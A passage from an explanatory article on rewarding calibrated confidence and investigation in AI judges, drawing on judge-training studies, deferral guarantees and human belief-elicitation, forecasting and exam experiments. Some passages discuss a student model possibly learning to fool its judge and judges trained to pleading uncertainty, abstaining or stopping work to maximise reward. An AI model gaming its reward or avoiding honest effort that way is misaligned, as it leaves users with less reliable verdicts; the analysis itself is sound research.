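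Agnihotri and Kapoor used the corrected probability as the reward for training a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO without the division. They compared this reward with several alternatives, including one from a judge built on the same base model that used the ordinary probability of writing each option. They corrected that judge in the same way.

| Reward | Student's accuracy on MATH500 | Judge's ECE on the student's answers |
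|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Judge using ordinary word probabilities | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

Training the student with the calibrated judge worked about as well as training it with the answer key, even though the judge saw no reference answers. Across 25,600 answers, the average reward the judge gave stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the student's true accuracy, and there was no sign that the student was learning to fool it.

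The evidence that calibration itself helped the student is weaker. The difference between the two judges was 1.3 points, well within the noise of a single training run. There is also reason to expect only a small effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels any error that lowers the scores of all eight answers to a problem by the same amount. In 57% of groups, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so better ranking of correct answers above wrong ones couldn't help in those groups.

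The judge was poorly calibrated on hard problems. A second experiment used 1,758 problems that the untrained student solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave these answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% were right. It gave only 65% of the right answers a probability above 0.5. The reward in this experiment included partial credit for correct steps, and right answers earned 0.73 on average, while wrong ones earned 0.41. The student still improved, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for a copy trained with the answer key on the same problems.

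The direction of the errors suggests that the correction partly reflected the success rate on the problems used to choose its two constants, where about 36% of solutions were right. The judge was too pessimistic on the full training set, where the student succeeded more often than that, and too optimistic on the hard problems, where the student succeeded less often. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest choosing new constants using about 100 labelled hard answers, but they haven't tested this in training. On computer code, solutions that the judge rated above 0.9 were right only 74% of the time, and 100 new labels reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

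Agnihotri and Kapoor work for FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested. They included strong controls, such as the random reward, and reported the failure on hard problems. But the training results come from one run per reward, with one student model, on mathematics only.

### Passing doubtful cases on, with a guarantee

A developer who only needs to decide which verdicts to accept can do without perfect calibration. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold from data instead of trusting the judge's number. Suppose the developer wants at least 90% of accepted verdicts to agree with people. The method has four steps:

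1. Collect a few hundred cases with human labels and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and count the disagreements among the verdicts above it.
3. Calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given that count.
4. If this upper limit is at most 10%, lower the threshold and repeat. Stop when the limit exceeds 10%, and use the last threshold that passed.

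The upper limit protects against lucky samples. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 22 verdicts would be 0.9²², or just under 10%. So if the developer tolerates a 10% risk that the guarantee fails, even a judge with no disagreements needs at least 22 accepted verdicts before a threshold can pass.

Jung and colleagues repeated this on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries, with 500 human-labelled cases each time. The guarantee held in 90.8% of splits, and their chain of judges decided 55.7% of cases. Simply accepting GPT-4's verdicts when its confidence was at least 0.9 covered 89.6% of cases but reached 90% agreement in only 42% of splits. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the simple rule succeeded in 0.1% of splits. Because of overconfidence, a developer who took the confidence number at face value would usually have missed the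 target.

The guarantee would hold even if the judge's confidence were meaningless, but the judge would then decide few cases or none. Better confidence estimates let it decide more cases. Jung and colleagues improved these estimates by showing the judge examples of five different people's preferences, one person at a time, and averaging the resulting probabilities. This cut GPT-4's ECE on one test set from 0.217 to 0.095. The cases on which their system abstained were also harder for people, who agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those cases and 90% on the rest.

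Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, object that the method assumes agreement rises with confidence, and show that it sometimes doesn't. This should reduce coverage more than safety, because if the most confident verdicts are unreliable, the test fails early and the judge decides few cases. Jin and colleagues train a small network to rank verdicts by how likely people are to agree with them, and report that this meets the target more often.

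*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a weaker guarantee that lets more verdicts through. It controls the error rate on average over the possible sets of labelled cases. With a target of 10%, each right verdict in the labelled set adds 0.1 to a budget and each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and a threshold passes if at least 1 is left. Ten right verdicts are enough if there are no errors, and each error requires nine more. The observed error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, just under the target. Because the guarantee applies only on average, the threshold from a particular labelled set may still give an error rate above 10%.

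*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, by the same team, sets one threshold for the judge's first verdict and another for its second attempt, which uses web search results. With a 20% error target, this method raised the share of cases that a Qwen3-8B judge decided from 7% to 82% on one set of factual questions. Judges decided far fewer cases under strict targets. At 5%, they decided between 3% and 21% of cases on the easiest set and almost none on the two hardest.

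The observed error rates stayed within the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. However, the proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the program picks the best of many pairs and may pick one that did well by chance. The team offers a stricter version that corrects for this.

All of these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues' method still worked when they chose thresholds using some chatbots' answers and applied them to others'. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* reports that its thresholds still worked after three months of changes in web search results. But the guarantees cover accepted verdicts as a whole, so a judge can meet a 10% error target overall and still be wrong in 30% of its accepted verdicts on code, if code is a small part of the mix.

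### Comparisons that nobody has run on judges

Most judges still learn from right-or-wrong rewards. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach, sometimes with "tie" or "unclear" among the permitted verdicts. No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons, with copies of one judge and the same labels:

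- a correctness reward against a Brier or log reward;
- the joint reward, correctness minus the Brier penalty, against either part alone, for a judge with more than two verdicts;
- payment for abstaining against a stated confidence with a threshold added later, at equal coverage;
- GRPO with and without the division, under a proper score;
- a judge trained to state probabilities against one trained only for correct verdicts and then corrected with a probe or temperature scaling.

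Adding a probe to a judge takes less compute than training it with a proper score, and Radharapu and colleagues' results show that it can work on familiar cases. They tested the J1 judges, which learned from a correctness reward. With a probe, the largest J1 judge had an ECE of 0.018 on PPE comparisons with a known correct answer. But nobody has trained the same judge with a proper score to see whether it would do better on unfamiliar cases.

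Results from other tasks may not carry over to judges. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast real-world events with five proper scoring rules. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUROC, but the log-trained model had the lowest calibration error. In Li and colleagues' test on judges, however, the Brier reward was best on calibration too. The two studies used different models, labels and questions, so a developer can't tell from either one which rule will give a new judge the most trustworthy confidence.

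## What have paid forecasters and test takers shown?

Economists have long tested people with the kind of controlled comparison that is missing for AI judges. They often pay participants according to the Brier score, which they call the quadratic scoring rule, to find out what they believe. In the clearest tests, economists tell people a probability and then pay them to repeat it, so any other answer is a misreport.

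### When people can see the payments

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) reports such a test with students in Pittsburgh, about 60 for each version. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn. Participants knew the chance of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and had to state it. Someone who stated a chance p of red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if the urn was red and 1 − p² if it was blue. This is the Brier score paid in chances of winning, a method that Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013.

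All participants read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else they learned about the payments:

| Information about the payments | Misreports, all rounds | Misreports, chance of red not 50% | Shifted towards 50%, same rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| A short description in words | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
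| The chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |

Showing people the exact incentives for honesty nearly doubled the rate of misreporting. Only 15% of those who saw them reported correctly in every round, compared with 50% of those who didn't.

The chances of winning may explain why. Suppose the chance of red is 80%. An honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 70% gives 91% if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue, or 83% overall. The participant gives up eight cents on average and gets much better protection against the unlikely outcome. One participant explained that staying at 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

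Some people may have combined the two chances incorrectly, which would explain why the calculator helped. But a separate test suggests that people also prefer some protection. Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the same pairs of lotteries without asking for a probability. When red had a 20% chance, 51% chose a pair closer to the middle than the one with the best overall chance of winning.

One of the paper's supporting results fits its explanation less well. Another group wasn't given the numbers at the start and learned their chance of winning only after each round. Their rate of misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two, which the paper treats as further evidence of a pull towards the centre. But when red's chance wasn't 50%, 27.5% of their final reports had moved towards the nearer extreme and only 8.7% towards the centre.

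These distortions can change a study's conclusions. When the team repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men rated their chance of winning a tournament 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well rated theirs. When the payments were shown on screen, the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Other payment methods have the same problem. Showing the payments increased misreports under the ordinary quadratic rule from 25.6% to 39.2%. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found an increase under a third method, which compares the stated probability with a randomly drawn lottery. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review by the Pittsburgh team, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

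The experiment measures only the effect of displaying the payments, because the students who saw no numbers were paid by the same rule as those who did. The 2022 paper cites earlier studies in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and paid reports were better than unpaid ones. Participants' honest beliefs may also differ from the probabilities they are told. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) suggest this is true of some people, having found reports more concentrated than the announced distribution. This can't explain the difference between the Pittsburgh groups, though, because all of them heard the same probabilities.

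### Risk aversion, stakes and side bets

The older explanation for cautious reports is risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a certain $50 to a 50% chance of $100, because the second $50 is worth less to them than the first. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reports maximize the average payment, but a risk-averse person will report more cautiously to make the payment more certain, even if the average is lower.

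Suppose the quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − p)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − p² dollars if it doesn't, where p is the reported probability, and a person's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money. Someone who believes the probability is 0.80 then does best by reporting about 0.74, and someone who believes it is 0.95 does best by reporting about 0.90. Someone who believes it is 0.5 still does best by reporting honestly, because the two payments are equal at 0.5 and there is no risk to reduce.

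Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, tested how such distortions depend on money, with 301 current and former students in Burkina Faso. The participants saw descriptions of dice-roll outcomes with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each outcome, they chose one of 149 pairs of payments. They would receive the first payment in the pair if the outcome occurred and the second if it didn't. The quadratic rule determined the pairs, so each choice corresponded to a probability. The standard version paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. In other versions, the researchers multiplied the payments by ten, made them hypothetical, added a bonus if the outcome occurred, or let participants bet up to 2,000 francs on it.

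This table shows the reports implied by the curves they fitted to the simplest events:

| Version | Report when the true chance is 15% | Report when it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard payments | 23% | 84% |
| Ten times higher | 40% | 67% |
| Ten times higher, but hypothetical | 18% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs if the event happens | 25% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs if the event happens | 26% | 74% |
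| Side bet that pays double | 30% | 78% |
| Side bet that pays fourfold | 27% | 73% |

With the highest payments, where a single good report could earn more than a graduate's monthly starting salary, people reported probabilities much closer to the middle. Hypothetical payments led to less bias but more careless answers. Over ten simple events, participants ranked neighbouring events in the wrong order 1.7 times on average with hypothetical payments, compared with 1.1 times with standard payments.

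The bonuses and side bets gave people a reason to use the scoring rule as insurance. Someone who already gains if the event happens can report a lower probability and collect more if it doesn't. Theory predicts that risk-averse people will report lower probabilities for every event when there is a bonus, but in the experiment people did this mainly for likely events, and by less than predicted. Risk aversion also can't explain why reports moved further towards the middle when the researchers described the same probabilities in a more complicated way, such as the sum of two dice.

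One remedy is to measure each person's distortion and reverse it. In *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) generalize proper scoring rules to people who don't simply maximize their average payment. They asked participants about uncertain statements, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861. They corrected each person's answers using that person's reports of known probabilities. If someone reports 0.74 for events with a known chance of 0.80, then 0.74 for the snow probably means 0.80 too. Developers similarly use labelled cases to correct a judge's confidence after training. The method takes many extra questions per person, and the results from Burkina Faso suggest a further weakness, since simple and complicated dice events would produce different corrections.

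Hossain and Okui's lottery payment avoids the need for a correction, at least in theory. If W is the chance of winning the prize and u is the person's satisfaction with an amount of money, expected satisfaction is

W × u(prize) + (1 − W) × u(0) = u(0) + W × [u(prize) − u(0)]

This rises linearly with W, however much the person dislikes risk. An honest report gives the highest W, so it is the best choice for any participant who prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

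The Pittsburgh results show that many people don't follow even this weak assumption when they can see both lotteries. In that experiment, measured risk aversion didn't predict who misreported under either the lottery payment or the ordinary quadratic rule. Risk aversion therefore seems a poor explanation for distortions at $8, though it may matter more when a month's salary is at stake. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less detail with sharper incentives. For example, a researcher who only needs to know whether the chance exceeds 30% could ask just that.

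### Why a contest rewards exaggeration

Forecasting tournaments often rank entrants by a proper score and give a prize only to the winner. This weakens the incentive for honesty, because a close second pays no more than last place. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

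Suppose three people forecast one event, and the best Brier score wins. You believe the event has a 70% chance of happening, and your rivals report 60% and 80%. If you honestly report 70%, you can't win, because 80% scores best if the event happens and 60% scores best if it doesn't. If you report 90% instead, you win if the event happens, which you think is 70% likely.

Luck matters less when a contest covers many events, but more when it has many entrants. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. If 1,024 entrants each claim certainty in a different combination, one of them will get a perfect score, and a forecaster who honestly reports uncertainty cannot win.

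Jens Witkowski, Rupert Freeman and colleagues proposed a repair in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), which again uses a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster wins the prize for a single event with probability

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

These probabilities add up to 1. Your report affects only your own score, and your chance of winning rises in a straight line with it, so any strictly proper score makes honesty the best policy. With a score of 1 minus the squared error, the example works out like this:

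| Your report | Chance of winning, best score takes all | Chance of winning, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30% | 32.3% |
| 0.70 (honest) | 0% | 33.7% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 32.3% |
| 1.00 | 70% | 30.7% |

When there are several events, the organizer holds one lottery per event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly if they regard the events as independent.

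The drawback is that luck strongly influences who wins. In the example, the honest forecaster gains only 1.4 percentage points over someone who reports 90%, and the organizer would need many events to reliably identify the better forecaster. If people in a contest respond to visible lotteries as the Pittsburgh students did, such a small advantage may not be enough to keep them honest either.

### Reputation and the weather

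Many professional forecasters are rewarded through their reputation instead of a score. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compare this motive with a contest and find that it can push forecasts towards what everyone already expects, the opposite of a contest's effect.

Suppose the public expects 2% economic growth, and an economist's private analysis points to 4%. The economist gives both figures equal weight and believes 3%. If the economist forecasts 3% and clients assume the forecast is honest, they will infer that the private analysis pointed to 4%. But the economist expects growth of about 3%, so that analysis will probably look wrong. The economist therefore forecasts 2.5%, so that clients will infer an analysis that pointed to 3%.

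Clients who understand this motive will stop taking forecasts at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, clients can then learn roughly what the forecaster thinks, but not the exact number. In a winner-take-all contest, by contrast, forecasts differ too much from one another.

Weather forecasting shows that professionals can be well calibrated. The US National Weather Service has published probabilities of rain since 1965. In *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984), Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that its forecasters' probabilities closely matched how often it rained. But this is weak evidence for any particular scoring rule, because the forecasters also had thousands of similar cases and learned the outcome within a day or so. Either advantage might have been enough to make them well calibrated.

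Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel, a commercial forecaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. Viewers mind getting caught in unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need, so a channel that wants to keep them has a reason to overstate small chances of rain. The commercial forecasters got the same quick feedback as the public ones, which suggests that feedback alone doesn't guarantee honest forecasting when the audience rewards something other than accuracy.

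### Guessing in exams

Exams that penalize wrong answers are the oldest large-scale test of rewarding abstention. Until 2016, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gave 1 point for a right answer, took away a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gave 0 for a blank. With five options, a blind guess earned 1/5 − (4/5) × (1/4) = 0 on average. A student who could rule out one option had a 1 in 4 chance of being right and gained 1/16 of a point on average by guessing. Chow's rule also puts the threshold for answering at a 1 in 5 chance of being right, since the penalty of 0.25 gives 0.25/1.25 = 0.20.

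Many students don't follow that rule, and differences in knowledge don't fully explain why. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT history tests and varied the penalty for wrong answers. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty. When there was one, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well and were equally confident. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores.

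A similar result appeared outside the laboratory when Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national university entrance exam. Katherine Coffman and David Klinowski estimate in *The Impact of Penalties for Wrong Answers on the Gender Gap in Test Scores* (2020) that this closed about 70% of the gender gap in skipped questions. The change made the exam fairer in this respect, but it also removed any reason to leave a question blank, so an examiner can no longer tell a guess from an answer the student knew.

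Abstention rates are therefore a poor measure of knowledge for both models and students. Two judges that each abstain on 30% of cases may differ greatly in how many of those cases they could have decided correctly. A developer can measure this by requiring a verdict on the cases where the judge abstained, as Che and colleagues did with their collapsed model.

### What carries over to a trained judge

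Human risk aversion doesn't carry over to an AI judge trained on average reward. A gain of 0.1 counts the same however much reward the judge has already earned, so rewarding it with lottery chances would only add noise. A bonus that depends on the reference label, but not on anything the judge writes, also doesn't change its best report. Such a bonus shifted people's reports because they wanted to even out their income.

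A developer can accidentally create risk aversion, though, by transforming the reward before training on it. If the software takes the square root of 1 minus the Brier score to keep rewards in a convenient range, a judge with a belief of 0.80 earns the most by reporting 0.74, like the risk-averse person in the earlier example. Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a fixed positive number does not have this effect.

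The small penalty for misreporting also applies to AI judges, because it comes from the Brier score and not from the people being scored. If a judge believes a verdict is 80% likely to be right, reporting 0.80 scores better than reporting 0.70 by 0.05 when the verdict is right and worse by 0.15 when it is wrong. The average advantage of honesty is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so it takes about 256 similar cases for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error. The students in Pittsburgh had ten rounds, so they could hardly have discovered the benefit of honesty by trial and error. A judge trained on tens of thousands of cases can discover it that way if it treats enough of them as similar.

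The contest problem also arises when a developer keeps only the best-scoring response. In a common method called rejection sampling, a model produces many responses to each case, and the developer trains it to imitate the one with the highest score. Suppose B is better in 70% of similar cases, and the responses to each case include every probability for B from 1% to 99%. The highest-scoring response gives B 99% when the label is B and 1% when the label is A, so the model is never trained to imitate the honest answer of 70%.

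After this training, the judge gives a probability of 99% in about 70% of such cases and 1% in the rest. Its average stated probability is still almost exactly 70%, but its expected Brier score is 0.41, compared with 0.21 for the honest judge. Selection among the responses produces this overconfidence even without deliberate exaggeration. Another strictly proper score wouldn't help, because with two possible outcomes all such scores rank the responses in the same order. Scoring each response against many labels for the same case would help. If seven out of ten experts prefer B, a response of 70% gets the best average score.

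Choosing among training runs is less risky with a large test set. Suppose two judges assess cases where the true probability is 70%, and one honestly reports 0.70 while the other reports 0.90. On ten test cases, the overconfident judge gets the better Brier score 15% of the time and ties another 23%. On 100 cases, it wins only about 1% of the time. A developer who compares hundreds of runs is more likely to pick one that was merely lucky, and should score the winner again on cases not used to choose it. Witkowski and colleagues' lottery would help little here, because the runs aren't competing strategically and the lottery would often select a worse judge.

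Public leaderboards for AI judges are contests between people. A team that gains publicity only by finishing first has the same incentive to gamble as a forecaster in a tournament, even if the leaderboard uses a strictly proper score. Small test sets and unlimited entries strengthen that incentive.

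## How can a reward make a judge investigate instead of pleading uncertainty?

Suppose a judge compares two answers without reading either, picks one at random and states a confidence of 0.5. It is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. It has also reported its belief accurately, so a strictly proper score gives it no reason to state a different confidence. But if careful reading would have shown which answer is better, the judge could have avoided the uncertainty it honestly reported to the user.

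Proper scores give a judge some reward for finding out more, because a better-informed forecast has a better expected score, but the gain can be very small. In the example with 100 cases, a judge that tells the clear cases from the unclear ones has a Brier score only 0.0294 better than a judge that says 0.81 every time. If the effort of telling them apart takes more than 0.0294 off the reward per case, the judge does best by not trying. A correctness reward wouldn't help, because both judges give the same verdicts.

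### How much does the work earn?

The following comparison is a new calculation, not a published result. A judge must choose the better of two answers and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. If it investigates, it will find that one answer has a probability of 0.5 + d of being better. It reports its confidence honestly whether or not it investigates.

| Reward | Expected reward without work | With work | Gain | Gain if d = 0.2 | Gain if d = 0.05 |
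|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | −0.25 | −0.25 + d² | d² | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Correctness only | 0.5 | 0.5 + d | d | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.25 | (0.5 + d)² | d + d² | 0.24 | 0.0525 |

If investigating reduces the reward by 0.1, a judge trained only on the Brier score should investigate only when it expects to end up at least about 82% sure (d above about 0.32). With the joint reward, the threshold falls to about 59% (d above about 0.09). Most of that incentive comes from the correctness part. The Brier part adds little, but it is the only part that rewards the judge for reporting its confidence honestly afterwards.

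The one exception to this division of labour is checking that can't change the verdict, which the Brier score rewards but a correctness reward does not. Suppose a judge gives B a probability of 0.8, and further checking would move that to 0.95 or 0.65 with equal chance. The judge will choose B either way, so checking doesn't raise its expected correctness reward, but it improves its expected Brier score by 0.15² = 0.0225.

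### Where the costs come from

A language model doesn't get tired, so a judge has no reason to avoid investigating unless the training set-up penalises it. Without a penalty, even a gain of d² favours investigating. A gain of that size isn't much harder to learn from, because Brier rewards also vary less from case to case. With d = 0.2, the average gain reaches twice its standard error after about 84 comparisons between investigating and guessing under the Brier score, and after about 46 under the other two rewards.

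However, developers often add penalties. Suppose they subtract 0.00001 of reward per token to discourage rambling. A judge that could reach 0.7 by thinking longer should then use at most 4,000 extra tokens to get there under the Brier score, but up to 24,000 under the joint reward.

A length limit also discourages investigation if a response that runs out of space earns nothing. With a reward of 1 minus the squared error, saying 0.5 at once earns 0.75, and finishing the work earns 0.79 on average. The judge should therefore say 0.5 at once if the chance of running out of space is more than about 5%. Under a correctness reward, the work remains worthwhile until that chance reaches about 29%. This may be relevant to the mathematics verifier whose ratings clustered at the midpoint when its responses ran out of space, although its reward was a log score.

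Tool budgets can have a stronger effect. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained small Qwen3 judges to write and run code before deciding. In one test case, a user had asked for a letter written in capitals with at least 40 Os. The trained judge used code to count 58 Os in the first response and 60 in the second, found that the second wasn't all in capitals, and chose the first. The original model, counting without code, got 23 and 20 and chose the wrong response.

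In this study, a correct verdict earned a reward of 1, but only 0.1 if the judge used more than three tool calls, produced a code error or broke a formatting rule. On questions of safety and general helpfulness, any tool call also reduced the reward to 0.1. If the judge has made three calls and is 60% sure of its verdict, stopping has an expected reward of 0.6, while a fourth call that made it certain would earn only 0.1. The cap keeps the cost of running the judge low, but it also teaches the judge to stop investigating after the third call, even when it is still unsure.

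Within those limits, the correctness reward taught the judges to use the tool well. Before training, the 8B model chose the right answer in 65.5% of pairs without code and 65.7% with it. After training with code, it reached 75.7%. Some of that gain came from practice at judging, so a control model trained on the same data without code gives better evidence of the tool's effect. The control did worse than the code-trained model on reasoning and instruction-following, and slightly better on chat and safety. The judges didn't state their confidence, so the study doesn't show whether they knew when three calls weren't enough.

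Rewarding a judge for abstaining also weakens its incentive to investigate, because a judge that keeps working gives up a certain reward. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A judge that can raise its chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.7 by working then expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from working and 0 from guessing. If abstaining earns nothing, the work gains it 0.4. If abstaining earns 0.3, the work gains only 0.1, and if abstaining earns more than 0.4, the judge should abstain without reading the case. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning for a fixed reward, which developers can adjust to control how often it gives up. This can save computation on hopeless cases, but a reward that is too high will also lead the model to quit cases that more reasoning would have settled.

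### Scoring rules designed for effort

Economists have studied how to pay an expert for both gathering information and reporting it honestly. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) considers an expert who can either do a fixed amount of work or none. The payment must stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, and an honest report must have an expected payment at least as high as any other report. The aim is to maximize the difference in expected payment between working and not working.

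The best rule has a payment curve shaped like a V, with its point at the expert's starting belief. Work moves the belief away from that point, and the payment rises steeply from the first small move. The Brier score's curve is a smooth bowl, which hardly rises above its tangent for small moves. For an expert who starts at 0.5, the V-shaped rule pays 1 if the expert backs the right side and 0 otherwise, which is a correctness reward.

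For other starting points, the best rule is a different bet. Suppose 80% of the answers a judge sees are correct, and checking would move its belief to 0.95 or 0.65 with equal chance. The judge bets on whether this answer is more or less likely to be correct than usual. A bet on "more" earns 0.25 if the answer is correct, and a bet on "less" earns 1 if it is wrong. Without checking, either bet has an expected reward of 0.20. Checking raises this to 0.294, a gain of 0.094. The gain from checking is about four times smaller under the Brier score, at 0.0225, and zero under a correctness reward. The bet's rewards in effect count each wrong answer four times as heavily as each correct one.

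The bet shows only whether the judge's belief is above or below 80%, so a judge that is 81% sure and one that is 99% sure make the same bet and earn the same reward. A developer therefore can't use the bet to send every verdict with less than 90% confidence to a person. According to the paper, slightly changing the curve makes the rule strictly proper with almost no loss of effort, but the penalty for misreporting is then slight too.

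The joint reward weights correctness and the Brier score equally. It ranges from −1 to 1, so rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 halves its gain for d = 0.2 from 0.24 to 0.12, below the 0.20 for correctness alone. Cutting the Brier weight to a tenth would raise the rescaled gain to 0.185. This trade-off is serious when the reward is money, but developers aren't short of reward points. Multiplying the whole reward by ten has the same effect on effort as dividing the length penalty by ten.

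*Optimization of Scoring Rules* also shows how far the Brier score can fall short of the best rule. If the best rule offers a gain of c for working, the Brier score may offer as little as c², as in the example above, where 0.20 became 0.04. The shortfall is proportionally smaller when the work is more decisive. If the work moves the judge from 0.5 to certainty, the gain is 0.50 under the best rule and 0.25 under the Brier score. If the developer doesn't know the judge's starting beliefs, no fixed rule can guarantee much more than the Brier score does. When the best tailored rule would offer 0.01, the Brier score guarantees 0.0001, and no fixed rule can guarantee more than about 0.0009.

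When a judge grades several criteria, averaging its rewards across them can leave it little incentive to investigate. Suppose it marks an answer on ten yes-or-no criteria, starting with a probability of 0.5 on each, and one careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each criterion. If its reward is the average of ten correctness rewards, reading raises the expected reward from 0.50 to only 0.55. If the judge may choose one criterion to be graded on, reading raises the expected reward to about 0.83, because there is a 65% chance that at least one criterion is settled. The paper proves that this kind of rule is best when the criteria are symmetric. The rule again gives up detail, since the judge has no reason to report honestly on the other nine criteria.

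### When the work comes in small steps

Real investigation is rarely all or nothing, since a judge can always run one more search or check one more step. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, model this with an expert who must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow. Today the expert can flip the coin any number of times, at a cost of c per flip. After n flips, one more flip raises the expected reward by about p(1 − p)G″(p)/(2n²), where p is the true probability and G″ is the curvature of the scoring rule. The expert stops when this falls to c, so the number of flips is about

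n ≈ √( p(1 − p)G″(p) / 2c )

Under the Brier score, with p = 0.7 and a cost of 0.0001 per flip, the expert flips about 46 times and estimates p with a typical error of about 0.07. If flips cost 16 times as much, the expert makes about 11 and the error doubles. The expert also flips less when p is near 0 or 1, but under the log score the number of flips is the same for every p because the score's curvature cancels the factor p(1 − p).

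To compare rules fairly, Neyman and colleagues scaled them so that a perfectly informed expert would earn the same average reward under each. When each flip costs little, the expected error is 3% above the lowest possible with the log score, 10% above it with the Brier score and 17% above it with the spherical score. These differences are modest, since by the same formulas, cutting the cost of each flip by about a third would reduce the error as much as replacing the Brier score with the best rule. For a judge that works in small steps, a developer may therefore gain more from reducing the length penalty than from looking for a better proper score.

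### Failing to find evidence or failing to use it

A poor forecast may mean that the forecaster didn't find the evidence, or that it found the evidence and misjudged what it implied. Ye and colleagues separate these two errors. The information gap is the distance between the probability supported by all the available evidence and the probability supported by the evidence the agent found. The reporting gap is the distance between that second probability and the one the agent states. For any strictly proper score, the agent's average shortfall from a perfect forecaster is the sum of the two gaps.

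Suppose the articles an agent finds support a probability of 0.7, but the agent says 0.8. The full record would support 0.9 in half of such cases and 0.5 in the other half. Under the Brier score for a single probability, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. Their sum, 0.05, is also the average squared distance between 0.8 and what the full record supports. An agent that honestly said 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated and have no reporting gap, but it would still have the information gap, which is four-fifths of the total.

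The team trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from a prediction market. For each forecast date, the agent could search and read news published up to that date and run calculations. Its reward was the negative Brier score, with small penalties for badly formatted output. The reward included no bonus for searching and no penalty for length, up to a limit of 80 rounds and 200 tool calls. Training improved its Brier score (on a scale from 0 to 2) from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another.

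To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers saved the articles that the agent had found before and after training. They gave each collection to models that had no tools and had to forecast from the articles alone. These are the Brier scores on the first set:

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Found before training | Found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
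| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every reader, including the two outside models, did better by 0.011 to 0.016 with the articles the agent found after training, so the agent had become better at finding generally useful evidence. With the same articles, the trained reader beat the untrained one by about 0.06, roughly four times as much. A Brier reward can therefore improve an agent's search, but here it mostly improved the reporting.

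That fits the calculation that the Brier score gives little reward for small gains in information, but doesn't confirm it. The untrained agent's articles already improved its forecasts by 0.1, which may have left less to gain from searching. Also, nobody trained a copy with a correctness reward for comparison.

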